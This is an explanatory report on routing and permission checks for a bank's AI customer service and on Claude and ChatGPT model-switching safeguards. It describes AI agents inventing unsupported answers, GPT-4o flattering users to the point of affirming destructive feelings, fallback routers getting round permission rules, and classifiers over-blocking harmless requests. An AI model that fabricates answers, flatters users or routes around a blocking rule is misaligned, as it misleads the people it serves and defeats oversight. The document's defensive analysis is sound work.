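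*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies out-of-scope questions, which are reasonable questions that fall outside the agent's task and that it lacks the information to answer. In one case, an agent asks a colleague to approve the deletion of some code repositories, and the colleague responds with an unexpected question. The agent answers "1-2 weeks", although nothing it has read supports that estimate.

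To repeat such cases reliably, the researchers froze each conversation just before the agent's reply and gave the same text to different models. The models invented an answer or otherwise ignored the problem in 27 to 50% of cases, including 32% for GPT-4o and 37% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another language model judged the replies and agreed with human annotators on about three quarters of a sample. These 2025 rates are out of date, as the models tested are now well behind the frontier. But the results show why an error log does little to reveal these mistakes, because an invented estimate looks like any other reply.

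The bank can still give the general model a list of regulated subjects and tell it to return those requests. If the router misses 10 requests for advice a day and the model returns 60% of them, four remain. The actual number would probably be higher, because wording that misleads the router may also mislead the model.

### Paraphrases and near-miss pairs

The bank should test requests that don't contain the catalogue's vocabulary, so that it finds gaps before customers do. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) lists five kinds of rewrite, in order of distance from the original: typing errors, synonyms, changed syntax, full paraphrases, and versions padded with irrelevant detail. *Routing Without Embeddings* has a language model rewrite each query once for each type of change, with an instruction to preserve every fact. For its regulated services, the bank can add a list of banned words taken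 from the catalogue entry. Someone who knows the rules should then check that each rewrite still means the same thing, because removing "should I" can turn a request for advice into a request for facts.

*When is Routing Meaningful?* measures whether all versions of a query go to the same place. The bank also has to check that this is the right place, because a router that sends every version to the general model is perfectly consistent even when a more specific tool should handle the query.

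The bank should report recall separately for requests with and without telltale words. If the router catches 98% of advice requests that contain them and 60% of those that don't, and 30% of real advice requests don't, its overall recall is

0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.87.

A test made up only of the first kind would show a recall of 98%. The bank can estimate the real mix from requests that customers made to staff by phone or in a branch, because the router didn't sort them.

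Each regulated service needs its own accuracy figure. In *Runtime Burden Allocation for Structured LLM Routing in Agentic Expert Systems* (2026), accuracy on ordinary chat stayed near 89% in most configurations, even when accuracy on specialist requests fell sharply.

If the bank measured only recall, a router that sends everything to the regulated layer would score perfectly. The paired design in AgentAbstain avoids this problem, and the bank can adapt it by writing pairs of similar requests that belong in different layers.

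| Regulated request | Near miss | Correct route for the near miss |
|---|---|---|
| "Should I stay in the Northern fund at 0.4%?" | "Does the Northern fund still charge 0.4%?" | Fund facts |
| "You charged me twice, and I want it put right" | "Did you charge me twice?" | Account analysis |
| "Freeze my card" | "What happens if I freeze my card?" | Card support |
| "What would you do with £20,000 if you were me?" | "What does £20,000 earn in a year at 3%?" | General model |

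The router scores a point only if it gets both requests right. If it ignored the text and sent a share r of requests to the regulated layer at random, it would separate the layers correctly in at most r(1 − r) of the pairs, which is never more than 25%. If it sent everything to the regulated layer, it would score zero. (Customers who deliberately word requests to avoid a check call for different tests.)

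### Sampling the general model's traffic

Written tests cover only the gaps somebody has thought of. To find the others, the bank has to read some of the requests that reached the general model.

Suppose reviewers read 300 of these requests, chosen at random, and find no regulated ones. If a share p of the traffic is regulated, the probability of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

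p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The result is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 1%, using the approximation 3/n. If the general model receives 100,000 requests a day, about 1,000 of them could still be regulated requests.

A clean sample is also likely when there is a real problem. If the true number is 100 regulated requests a day, or 0.1%, a random sample of 300 will contain none of them 74% of the time. To bring the upper bound down to 10 a day, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 requests without finding one. These figures assume reviewers recognise every regulated request they read. If they spot only 80%, the bound for the sample of 300 rises from about 1,000 a day to about 1,240.

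Targeted sampling finds more cases for the same effort. The bank could select requests that scored just below the minimum for a regulated service, or that a slower, more accurate model flags afterwards. It could also search the general model's replies for phrases such as "I'd suggest moving", since a reply may contain advice even if the question gave no sign of it. Finally, it could review conversations that customers had shortly before buying or selling a fund.

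Suppose these filters select 2,000 of the 100,000 daily requests, and reviewers find 30 regulated ones in a random sample of 300 from those 2,000. This suggests that about 10% of the selected requests are regulated, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 14%, or 140 to 280 a day. The bank now has evidence of a serious gap and 30 real examples to add to its tests.

But the targeted sample gives no information about the other 98,000 requests. Even if a separate random sample of 300 from those found nothing, there could still be as many as about 970 regulated requests a day among them. The bank needs both samples because the filters look only for known subjects, while a random sample can also find others, such as a message from a customer who can't make a loan payment. If several such messages appear, the bank should write a new entry rather than adjust a threshold.

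## Checking permission before a matched service runs

After the router matches a request to the right service, the system still has to check whether that service may run. Suppose a customer types "Send a new card to 14 Mill Lane", and the router correctly matches this to protected operations. The system has to stop the request because the customer changed their address an hour ago, and the bank does not post cards to an address until it has been on the account for 30 days. Without this rule, a thief who got into an account could have a card sent to their own address.

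When a customer asks for help with a colleague's retirement card, no specialist matches and the general model may answer. When a request matches a specialist that the customer isn't permitted to use, the router also has no specialist to run. A simple fallback treats these two requests alike, although they need different responses.

| Situation | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No specialist matches | "Help me word a retirement card for a colleague" | Use the general model |
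| A specialist matches, but a detail is missing | "Send £400 to my landlord", from a customer with two landlords on file | Ask |
| A specialist matches, but is out of service | The same request while the payment service is down | Defer |
| A specialist matches, but a person should decide | "My nephew says I have to send him £400 today" | Hand over to staff |
| A specialist matches, but a rule forbids the action | "Send a new card to 14 Mill Lane" | Reject |

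### How a fallback gets round a rule

Suppose the router scores the card request at 0.81 for protected operations and 0.74 for card support. The permission check blocks protected operations, and a router that tries the next-best destination passes the request to card support, which can order replacements for faulty cards. The bank expected requests involving new addresses to go through protected operations, so it gave card support's ordering tool no rule about them, and the card is sent to 14 Mill Lane.

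Let p₁ be true if the rules permit the first-ranked destination, p₂ if they permit the second, and so on. If the router stops after a block, a service runs only when p₁ is true. If it keeps trying, something runs whenever

p₁ or p₂ or … or p_K

is true, so each extra destination gives a forbidden request another chance. The general model has no permission rule of its own, so a ranking that ends there never stops anything.

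The bank should attach the address rule to every tool that can order a card, but tool rules can't block advice, because the general model can give it without using a tool. Suppose the bank may not advise customers until they have answered questions about their income, and a customer who has not answered them asks, "Should I stay in the Northern fund?" If a rule blocks the investment advice service and the question then goes to the general model, the model could reply, "I'd stay." The bank therefore also has to stop looking for another match once a rule has blocked the best one.

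Some commercial routers do not distinguish a refusal from other errors by default. OpenRouter, for example, passes requests to models from many providers. According to its *Model Fallbacks* documentation, any error, including a moderation flag, can trigger the next model on the customer's list. That is sensible for an outage, but if a bank reported a refused permission as an ordinary error, the router could send the request to another model despite the refusal. LiteLLM's *fallback management* describes separate fallback lists for general errors, overlong inputs and content-policy errors, which at least lets a builder treat a block differently.

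*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined how LangChain and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents, run the tool that a model has chosen. Both look up the tool by name, and LangChain usually checks that the input has the right form. By default, neither checks a permission policy before running the tool, so the developer has to add that check.

A policy check also needs to distinguish a prohibition from the absence of a rule. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor, FORGE, that does this. FORGE blocks an action if any rule denies it, even if other rules allow it. If no rule denies the action and at least one allows it, the action proceeds. If no rule applies, FORGE follows a default that the operator chose in advance.

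### The RouteBR controller

In *Route Before Response*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) built RouteBR, a controller for a financial institution's customer service. It never tries a second destination after a block. It chooses among five services: advice, information lookup, account analysis, support and protected operations. Most of these services act on an object, which in the tests is usually an exchange-traded fund with a registered identifier.

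A language model interprets the request in a single call, using the message, recent conversation, descriptions of the services and a list of candidate objects. It doesn't receive the rules or the customer's current permissions, so it can't choose a service because the rules would allow it. It returns one object and a ranking of up to three services, with the primary service first.

Ordinary code first checks that the service and the object are on the registered lists and that the service can act on that kind of object. If the model's reply is malformed, the model gets one chance to correct the format without changing its choice, and a second failure stops the request. The code then goes through the rules in order of priority and applies the first one that matches. These rules cover safety concerns, unsupported requests, unavailable services, unclear scope, unresolved objects, unverified identity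 and missing permission for a protected operation. If none of them matches, a final rule allows the request.

If a is the service, o the object and b the result of the first matching rule, the route is

- b, if b is anything other than "allow";
- a question to the customer, if b is "allow" but a needs an object and o is unresolved;
- dispatch of a with o, if b is "allow" and o is valid for a.

The lower-ranked services stay in the log for engineers to inspect, and the code has no path by which they can run.

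Cao and colleagues illustrate this with two records that differ only in whether the customer has permission. In both, the customer requests the same protected operation on the same fund after the same conversation, so the model should propose the same service and object. When permission is true, no prohibition matches, the final rule allows the request, the object passes its check and the operation runs. When permission is false, the rule on missing permission matches first, and the system rejects the request before checking the object. A router that read only the customer's words would get at least one record wrong, because the words are identical and the correct outcomes differ.

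This design has two weak points. The last rule allows anything the earlier rules haven't stopped, so if somebody forgets to write a prohibition, the code allows what it should have blocked. The code also checks permission only for the service that the model named, so if the model labels "Should I stay in the Northern fund?" as information lookup, the rules on advice never apply. RouteBR therefore can't close the coverage gaps described in the previous section.

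### What the tests found

Cao and colleagues reconstructed 600 test cases from recurring kinds of confidential request at a real financial institution. The system should run a service in 262 of them and stop in one of four ways (clarify, defer, hand over or reject) in the other 338. A false dispatch occurs when the system runs a service for a request it should have stopped, and a false block occurs when it stops a request it should have served.

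The main comparison tested RouteBR against two baselines that each produced the whole route in a single model call. Both baselines were given the customer's permissions, but only one also had the rules in its prompt. All three systems ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The comparison used 200 cases, together with 40 pairs in which only one recorded fact about the situation differs. A route counted as exact if it had the right service and object, or the right kind of stop.

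| System | Exact routes, 200 main cases | Pairs with both routes right | False dispatches | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteBR | 97.5% | 37 of 40 | 0 of 166 | 1 of 114 |
| One call, without the rules | 41.0% | 4 of 40 | 127 of 166 | 2 of 114 |
| One call, with the rules | 95.5% | 40 of 40 | 1 of 166 | 2 of 114 |

The baseline without the rules chose the right service in 94.0% of the main cases, but only 41.0% of its routes were exact. It made 118 errors, including false dispatches in 96 of the 126 cases that should have stopped. RouteBR's model was hardly better at choosing services, picking the wrong one in 10 of the 200 cases, so almost all of the difference between the two systems comes from the rules. A model can be expected to break rules it has never seen, but a team that measured only the choice of service would have scored the baseline at 94% and might well have released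 it.

The baseline with the rules came much closer to RouteBR, getting 191 main cases right against RouteBR's 195, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.344). That p-value implies that exactly one of the two systems was right in only 10 cases, RouteBR in seven and the baseline in three. The baseline did better than RouteBR on the pairs. RouteBR's zero false dispatches in 166 cases are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8%, by the same calculation as for a clean sample of the general model's traffic.

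The study does not show that code selects the right route more often than a model that has read the rules. The case for code is that it always gives the same result for the same proposal, permissions and rules, and that an engineer can find out which rule decided the result. A bank can also replace the model without changing what the rules permit.

RouteBR's own errors came from the model. In all three missed pairs, the model confused account analysis with information lookup. The code applied the rules correctly to all six requests, but the wrong service ran for the three requests they allowed. These do not count as false dispatches, because some service should have run. A false-dispatch rate of zero therefore doesn't mean that every customer reached the right service. Four of the five wrong routes in the main cases involved the same confusion. In the fifth, the model labelled a support request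 as advice. Advice needs an object and the request had none, so the system asked an unnecessary question.

In five more main cases, the model chose the wrong service, but the system still correctly stopped the request. If the institution later lifted the rules that stopped these requests, the model's mistakes would start to reach customers.

Cao and colleagues also tested RouteBR with parts switched off. Without the permission check, it ran all 40 of the paired requests that it should have stopped, and exact routes on the pairs fell from 96.2% to 46.2%. Without the part that matches objects to registered identifiers, it blocked all 22 of the requests that should have run, out of a separate set of 40, and exact routes on that set fell from 100% to 45%. Both results follow almost by definition from what the researchers removed. The second test also produced no false dispatches, which shows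 why that figure should always be reported with the number of false blocks.

Six models ran in the same controller on a further 160 cases. The share of cases routed exactly ranged from 95.6% for GPT-5.2 to 97.5% for three others, and no model produced a false dispatch. False blocks varied more, from none with Qwen3.8 Max to 6.6% with GPT-5.2, and median times ranged from 1.0 to 2.3 seconds. In one of the 960 runs, the model's output was still invalid after the repair, and the system stopped the request as designed.

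These results come from a controlled test in which no live service ran, and several features of the test favour the code. The permissions and rules are synthetic, and the correct outcomes follow from the same rules that the code applies. The record of the customer's permissions is always accurate, whereas a bank's may be out of date. Three engineers from the institution agreed the labels together, so the test does not show how often they would have disagreed working separately.

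The rules also test only whether a recorded value equals a given one. The study doesn't cover rules about a range or a date, such as the bank's 30-day rule for a new address. It also doesn't cover requests that need two services.

### Which rules code can enforce

RouteBR's rules are easy for code to apply because the researchers designed them that way. A company's existing policy may include rules that no program can check. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a policy consists of such rules. They study symbolic guardrails, which are fixed checks in program code rather than a second model that judges what the first one is doing.

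A review of 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security found that 85% did not state requirements precisely enough to be verified. Many stated none, and others had instructions such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. A bank with an equally vague policy has to make it precise before code can enforce it.

Hong and colleagues then sorted the individual requirements in three policies, for an airline's agent, an in-car assistant and an assistant for medical records.

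| Policy | Requirements | Code can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 51 | 42 |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 17 |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple checks are enough for 88 of the 93 requirements. The most common check compares values before a tool runs, such as the signed-in user and the owner of the ticket they want to cancel. Others restrict the form of the model's output, have the user confirm on a fixed screen, or show a prewritten reply. The remaining five need code that tracks the order of actions or the flow of information. The figure for the medical policy is the least certain because language models wrote that policy for the study.

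Most of the 33 requirements that code can't enforce concern tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense, such as whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation. Sometimes a company can replace one of these with a stricter or cruder rule. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking compensation until the customer has typed the word "compensation". Code can check this, but the rule would also turn away customers who ask for their money back.

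The bank's rules divide in a similar way.

| Bank rule | Can code enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Only the account holder can move money out of the account | Yes, by comparing the signed-in customer with the owner |
| The customer must confirm each payment | Yes, with a fixed confirmation screen |
| No card goes to an address less than 30 days old | Yes, by comparing two dates |
| No advice until the customer has answered questions about income | Partly: code can see whether the answers exist, but a model or classifier has to recognise a request for advice |
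| Replies must not put pressure on the customer to buy | No, because this depends on a judgement about wording |

Hong and colleagues ran agents on all three policies with and without the checks, always including the full policy in the agents' instructions. Without the checks, the agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks. The rate was lowest for GPT-5 on the airline tasks and highest where users deliberately tried to get a rule broken. With the checks, the agents broke none of these rules, because the code rejects every call that would break one.

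The checks did not reduce the number of tasks that agents completed. With GPT-5, the success rate rose from 68% to 70% on the airline tasks, from 59% to 72% on the in-car tasks, and from 59% to 67% on the medical records tasks when the agent had the same set of tools. Only the last two increases were significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that a block helps because the agent receives an error message identifying the broken rule and can look for a permitted way to finish the task.

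Unlike RouteBR, which never tries again after a block, Hong and colleagues' tests let an agent retry, but the agent faces the same checks on every attempt, so it can succeed only by complying. The card reached 14 Mill Lane because the second attempt went through a tool without the check. The bank can let an agent correct a blocked payment, for example by getting the missing confirmation, but it must not pass the request to a service that the rule doesn't cover.

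The agent also must not be able to meet a condition just by claiming it is met. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a permission check that accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages. If the model writes that the customer has approved a transfer, the check ignores that claim. Each approval covers only one attempt, so the agent needs a new confirmation before it can retry a failed payment.

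### Failing closed and its cost

A system fails closed if, when a check fails, it stops, asks or hands over to a person instead of proceeding. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) applies this to cases where the check can't give a proper answer, so the system denies permission if the agent's credentials are invalid, expired or suspended, or if the rules are unavailable.

Whether a system fails closed can depend on how a rule is phrased. Yu and colleagues distinguish a prohibition, which blocks an action while a condition holds, from a precondition, which blocks it until a condition holds. Suppose the bank's identity service times out, so the record has no result for the identity check. The rule "Block the payment if the customer failed the check" lets the payment through because no failure is on record, while "Block the payment until the customer has passed the check" stops it. The bank should write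 its rules for protected operations in the second form and end that list with a denial, though RouteBR's final "allow" is reasonable for fund facts.

A faulty precondition, however, can block everything. Yu and colleagues had a language model turn written policies into rules and found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer. One rule blocked every tool until the customer had authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no tool could ever run. Another required the customer's approval for read-only tools, so even checking a flight's status would have needed confirmation. Their software finds such defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools, without using a model.

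Some bad rules pass that comparison. A telecom company's instruction was to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The software turned it into a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when staff need to send them. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule over recorded conversations that had ended successfully, where it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%). The bank can replay each new rule over its own records before the rule goes live, and look closely at any that would have blocked most of the successful uses of a tool.

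Even a low rate of false blocks adds up when a task takes many steps. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested a language model as a guard on recorded runs with about 15 calls each, and counted a run as blocked if the guard objected to any call in it. One version of the guard blocked 66.67% of the runs that had broken no rule. The sample is small, since the reported percentages fit 12 runs out of 18. But if a guard wrongly blocks a share f of calls, independently of each other, the share of harmless 15-call runs with at least one false block is

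1 − (1 − f)¹⁵.

This is 14% when f is 1% and 66% when f is 7%. The bank should therefore count false blocks per completed task as well as per call.

The effect on customers also depends on the kind of rule. Palumbo and colleagues found that enforcing an airline's customer-service rules raised task success from 74.7% to 81.5%. On a different benchmark, a rule that tracks whether untrusted text may have influenced an action reduced success on ordinary tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%, although far fewer attacks succeeded. A rule this broad also blocks legitimate work, such as paying a bill whose details come from a document.

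When a rule clearly forbids an action, the bank has nothing to weigh. The harder decision comes when the check itself is unavailable. Suppose the permission service is down while 1,000 payment instructions arrive, and it would have refused 10 of them. If each wrongly made payment costs £400 and each false block costs £5 in phone calls, letting everything through costs £4,000 and stopping everything costs £4,950. In general, if a wrong payment costs L and a false block costs B, stopping is cheaper on average only when the share of legitimate requests is below

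L/(L + B),

which here is 400/405, or 98.8%.

On those figures, the bank would save a little by failing open. But the share of bad requests won't stay at 1% once thieves learn that payments go through unchecked during an outage. With 50 bad requests instead of 10, letting everything through costs £20,000 and stopping everything costs £4,750. Holding the instructions until the service recovers is cheaper than either. If the delay costs £1 for each of the 990 legitimate customers, the total in the original case is £990. A customer whose rent is due today may not be able to wait, and for them an identity check by phone with a member of staff is better than a queue.

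While an instruction is held, the customer's permission may also change. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) studies permissions withdrawn between the check and the action. In one test, the system refused six attempts at a first check and three more at execution, including one that had lost approval since the first check. The bank should therefore check permission again when the payment service runs, even if the instruction passed when the customer typed it.

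## Sending restricted subjects to a different model and telling the user

An AI system can send a request on a restricted subject to a different model instead of refusing it, asking the user a question or delaying the answer. Claude and ChatGPT have both done this, using a classifier to detect any request that touches on a restricted subject. The model that receives the request is either less capable or more cautious than the one the user chose.

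In this variant, the developer has a very strong model but doesn't want it to help every user with certain subjects, so it gives some users a weaker model's answer. This limits the answer, whereas the bank's regulated layer improves it, because the advice service knows the rules on advice and can ask about the customer's income.

If a request is dangerous mainly because the first model is unusually good at the task, sending it to a weaker model removes much of the danger and can still help people who meant no harm. But a weaker model is no safer when the request breaks a rule whichever model answers it. A small model can tell a customer to sell the Northern fund as easily as a large one can, and a card went to 14 Mill Lane because a router passed a forbidden request to a second service. The bank therefore can't use this method for advice or payments, but it will still encounter it if its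 general model comes from a company that switches models.

### How Claude switches models

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos goes to a small group of vetted partners with some safeguards lifted. Fable is open to everyone and has extra classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect possible misuse and stop the main model from responding. In its launch announcement, Anthropic listed three subjects for the classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's outputs to train another). Requests on these subjects went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model. A fourth subject, the development of frontier language models, had a different, hidden safeguard for the first few days.

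Anthropic describes the current procedure for its apps in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Classifiers check every request along with everything else the model reads, including memory, files, search results and material from connected services, so text the user didn't type can trigger a block. When a classifier blocks a request, the system reruns it on an Opus model in the same conversation. The user sees a notice about the switch and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it.

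The conversation then stays on Opus until the user selects Fable again, so the weaker model also answers harmless later questions. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation and they decide whether to send it to a less capable model.

The rules differ by model. This table combines the rules for Fable with those in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

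| Subject of the request | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing exploits | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology and toxicology | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No switch |
| A narrow set of frontier model development tasks | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers | No switch |
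| Distillation, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning | An Opus model answers | No answer | No answer |

Opus 5 answers biology questions itself because Anthropic judges it less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects that could lead to serious risk. Its safeguards are similar to those of Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 is more capable, so Anthropic gave it biology classifiers like Fable 5's. A developer who upgrades from Opus 5 may therefore find that Opus 5.5 hands another model biology questions that Opus 5 answered.

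Running a careful check on every request would be slow and expensive. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the cybersecurity check on Opus 5 has two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and passes anything suspicious to a second model that evaluates the input and output. As with the cascades used for matching requests, anything the first stage misses never reaches the second model.

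Anthropic also runs verification programmes through which security teams and life scientists can apply for looser safeguards. These work like the permission checks in the previous section, so the same prompt can go to different models depending on whether the user is verified.

The newest version, Fable 5.2, came out in November 2026. It still sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. In Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two subjects accounted for nearly all the blocks, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic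 says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

### What a developer receives

By default, developers who call Claude through its API get no automatic switch to another model, and the request stops. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in their developer guide, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, that the response has the status code 200, which normally means success, and a field that gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. A second field may name the category, which at launch was cybersecurity, biology or the extraction of reasoning. This field can also be empty, so they advise developers to rely on the first.

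Suppose the bank's general model is Fable 5.1, and a customer pastes in a suspicious text message, asking what the link would have done to their phone. A cybersecurity classifier might flag the question and trigger a refusal. If the bank's software checks only for error codes, it will treat the refusal as a normal reply and may show the customer a blank message while a thief is trying to get into their account.

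The bank can instead name a fallback model in its request, and the API will retry a blocked request on that model. No account-wide setting does this. Bricken and colleagues warn that retry buttons and subagents (helper agents that handle part of a task) often build their own requests, and a developer can easily leave the fallback out of one.

When the fallback runs, the response names the model that answered, and its usage record lists every model that took part. The bank should check the usage record, because the rest of the response doesn't always mark the switch. If the classifier fires before any text has reached the user, a streamed reply begins with the fallback model's text and has no marker. Later turns that go straight to Opus because of an earlier block have no marker either.

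One answer can also come from two models. If the classifier fires partway through a streamed reply, the text so far stays and the fallback model continues from it. In a task with several agents, the agent that received the refusal moves to Opus while the others stay on Fable. In these cases, a label that names only the final model is incomplete.

The bank's customers never see the notice that appears in Claude's own apps. The bank has to read the usage record, write its own notice and keep the information with its other routing records.

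### The biology revision of August 2026

At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries on Fable 5. It expected many false positives, but says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August it released a revised classifier, which it describes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate restricted from permitted content, to describe harmless uses in detail. After consulting experts inside and outside the company, it produced new training data from those rules, retrained the classifier and tested it. Fable 5 could then answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a different model, so Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research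 or drug development.

Anthropic reports that the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. The figure comes from the company's own testing and measures how often the system switched models, not how often it switched by mistake. The same reduction could occur whether or not the new classifier misses dual-use requests that the old one caught. For example, if the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, 50 of them for dual-use requests, an 85% reduction would leave 150. If the new classifier still catches all 50 dual-use requests, the other 100 fallbacks are false positives. If it catches only 30, then 120 are false positives and 20 dual-use requests now reach Fable. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, which is weaker evidence than a measured rate of missed requests.

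*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes the change as a loosening, while Anthropic describes it mainly as a better way of telling harmless queries from dual-use ones. Both descriptions are partly right. The new rules permit subjects that the launch version blocked on purpose, so some of the 85% reflects a decision about what to allow. The rest would come from a classifier that applies the rules more accurately.

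As a safety margin, even the revised classifier blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. One reason is that legitimate research can look dangerous. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers know this and present dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

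The other reason is that one kind of error is much worse than the other. The rule for stopping payments during an outage applies here too, with L as the loss from answering a harmful request and B as the loss from switching models on a harmless one. If L is 10,000 times B, the classifier should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. A request that is 99.9% likely to be harmless would still be blocked, because its chance of being harmful is 1 in 1,000. The ratio is invented, but Anthropic does describe the possible harm as catastrophic. Switching models also makes B smaller than refusing would, since the user still gets an answer, and a smaller B justifies a lower cutoff. A better classifier reduces false positives without moving the cutoff, because it can assign a much lower probability of harm to a question about someone's cholesterol.

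### What Anthropic hid at launch

The company estimated that its classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and distillation would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. It also estimated that its safeguard on frontier model development would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These estimates aren't directly comparable because they cover different safeguards and use different units.

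The share of sessions affected can be much larger than the share of requests. Suppose 1,000 sessions have 20 requests each, and in 50 of them the eleventh request triggers a classifier. That is 5% of sessions but only 50 of 20,000 requests, or 0.25%. If each of those sessions then stays on Opus to the end, Opus writes 500 of the 20,000 answers, or 2.5%. A particular user's rate can also be far from the average. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark.

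Published accounts also disagree about what the hidden safeguard did. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* describes a refusal and redirection that the user couldn't see. Both contradict the original wording of the system card, the safety document Anthropic published with the model, which said that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). The user got an answer from Fable 5 itself, which Anthropic had deliberately made less effective.

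According to the passage, Anthropic could do this in three ways. It could alter the prompt before the model received it. It could use steering vectors, numbers added to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of parameters, as with the adapters in Adaptive Minds. The targets included work on training infrastructure and the design of machine-learning chips.

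Anthropic had disclosed the policy, but only in one paragraph of a 319-page document, and it didn't tell users when the policy affected an answer. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that criticism began within hours of the release. The next day, 10 June, Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that, starting that week, flagged requests would visibly switch to Opus 4.8, as requests flagged for cybersecurity and biology did. API users would receive a reason for the refusal. The revised *System Card* (2026) records the new behaviour in its changelog for 11 June. Accounts that describe a hidden switch therefore confuse the two versions of the policy, since the hidden version did not switch models.

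Critics objected both to the secrecy of the restriction and to the restriction itself. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, complained that Anthropic had restricted his access in an "under the table fashion". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he calls the visible cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but accepts them as consistent and within the company's rights. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction because Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others. Notifying users would not address his complaint. After the reversal, Willison similarly welcomed the notices but said Anthropic would do much better to drop this category of refusals.

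### ChatGPT's switch for sensitive conversations

Nine months earlier, in September 2025, OpenAI had begun testing a safety router in ChatGPT that moved individual messages to a stricter model when a conversation turned to what Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called "sensitive or emotional topics". The Decoder's *ChatGPT quietly switches to a stricter language model* reports that the stricter model could be GPT-5 or a variant that users identified as "gpt-5-chat-safety". ChatGPT didn't tell users about a switch unless they asked which model was answering.

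OpenAI first presented this kind of routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". The Decoder connects it with a spring 2025 update to GPT-4o, an earlier model. The update made the model so flattering and submissive that it sometimes affirmed destructive feelings, including suicidal ones, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Some users had become strongly attached to GPT-4o and complained that GPT-5 was colder. For them, an unannounced switch changed the assistant's character in the middle of a personal conversation.

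Users found that the router reacted to much more than acute distress. One technical review concluded that it often sent harmless emotional or personal messages to the stricter model, as well as questions about the assistant's persona or awareness. Users also found signs of a second route for messages that might be asking for something illegal. Critics called the practice patronising and said it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting adults. Users could only observe the system from outside, so their findings show some of its triggers but not how often it made mistakes.

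Switching models for a single message has an advantage over Claude's method, because the user gets the original model back as soon as the subject changes. But an unannounced switch is harder to follow this way, since two consecutive replies may come from different models. These details describe ChatGPT in September 2025 and are a poor guide to how it handles such messages now, because OpenAI described the router as a test and its models have changed since.

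### Whether to tell the user

The two companies' arrangements differed in who answered and in what the user could see.

| System | Who answered | What the user could see |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch, cybersecurity and biology | Opus 4.8 | A notice each time |
| Fable 5 at launch, frontier model development | Fable 5, with its help weakened | Nothing |
| Fable 5 after the June change, frontier model development | Opus 4.8 | A notice each time |
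| ChatGPT in September 2025, sensitive messages | A stricter model | The model's name, if the user asked |

Users who know about a switch can judge the answer accordingly, try another tool, report a mistake or apply for verified access. Without a notice, an engineer who receives deliberately weakened advice might spend days searching their own training code for an error that came from the advice. Notices also let people report wrongly blocked requests, and Anthropic uses those reports to narrow its classifiers.

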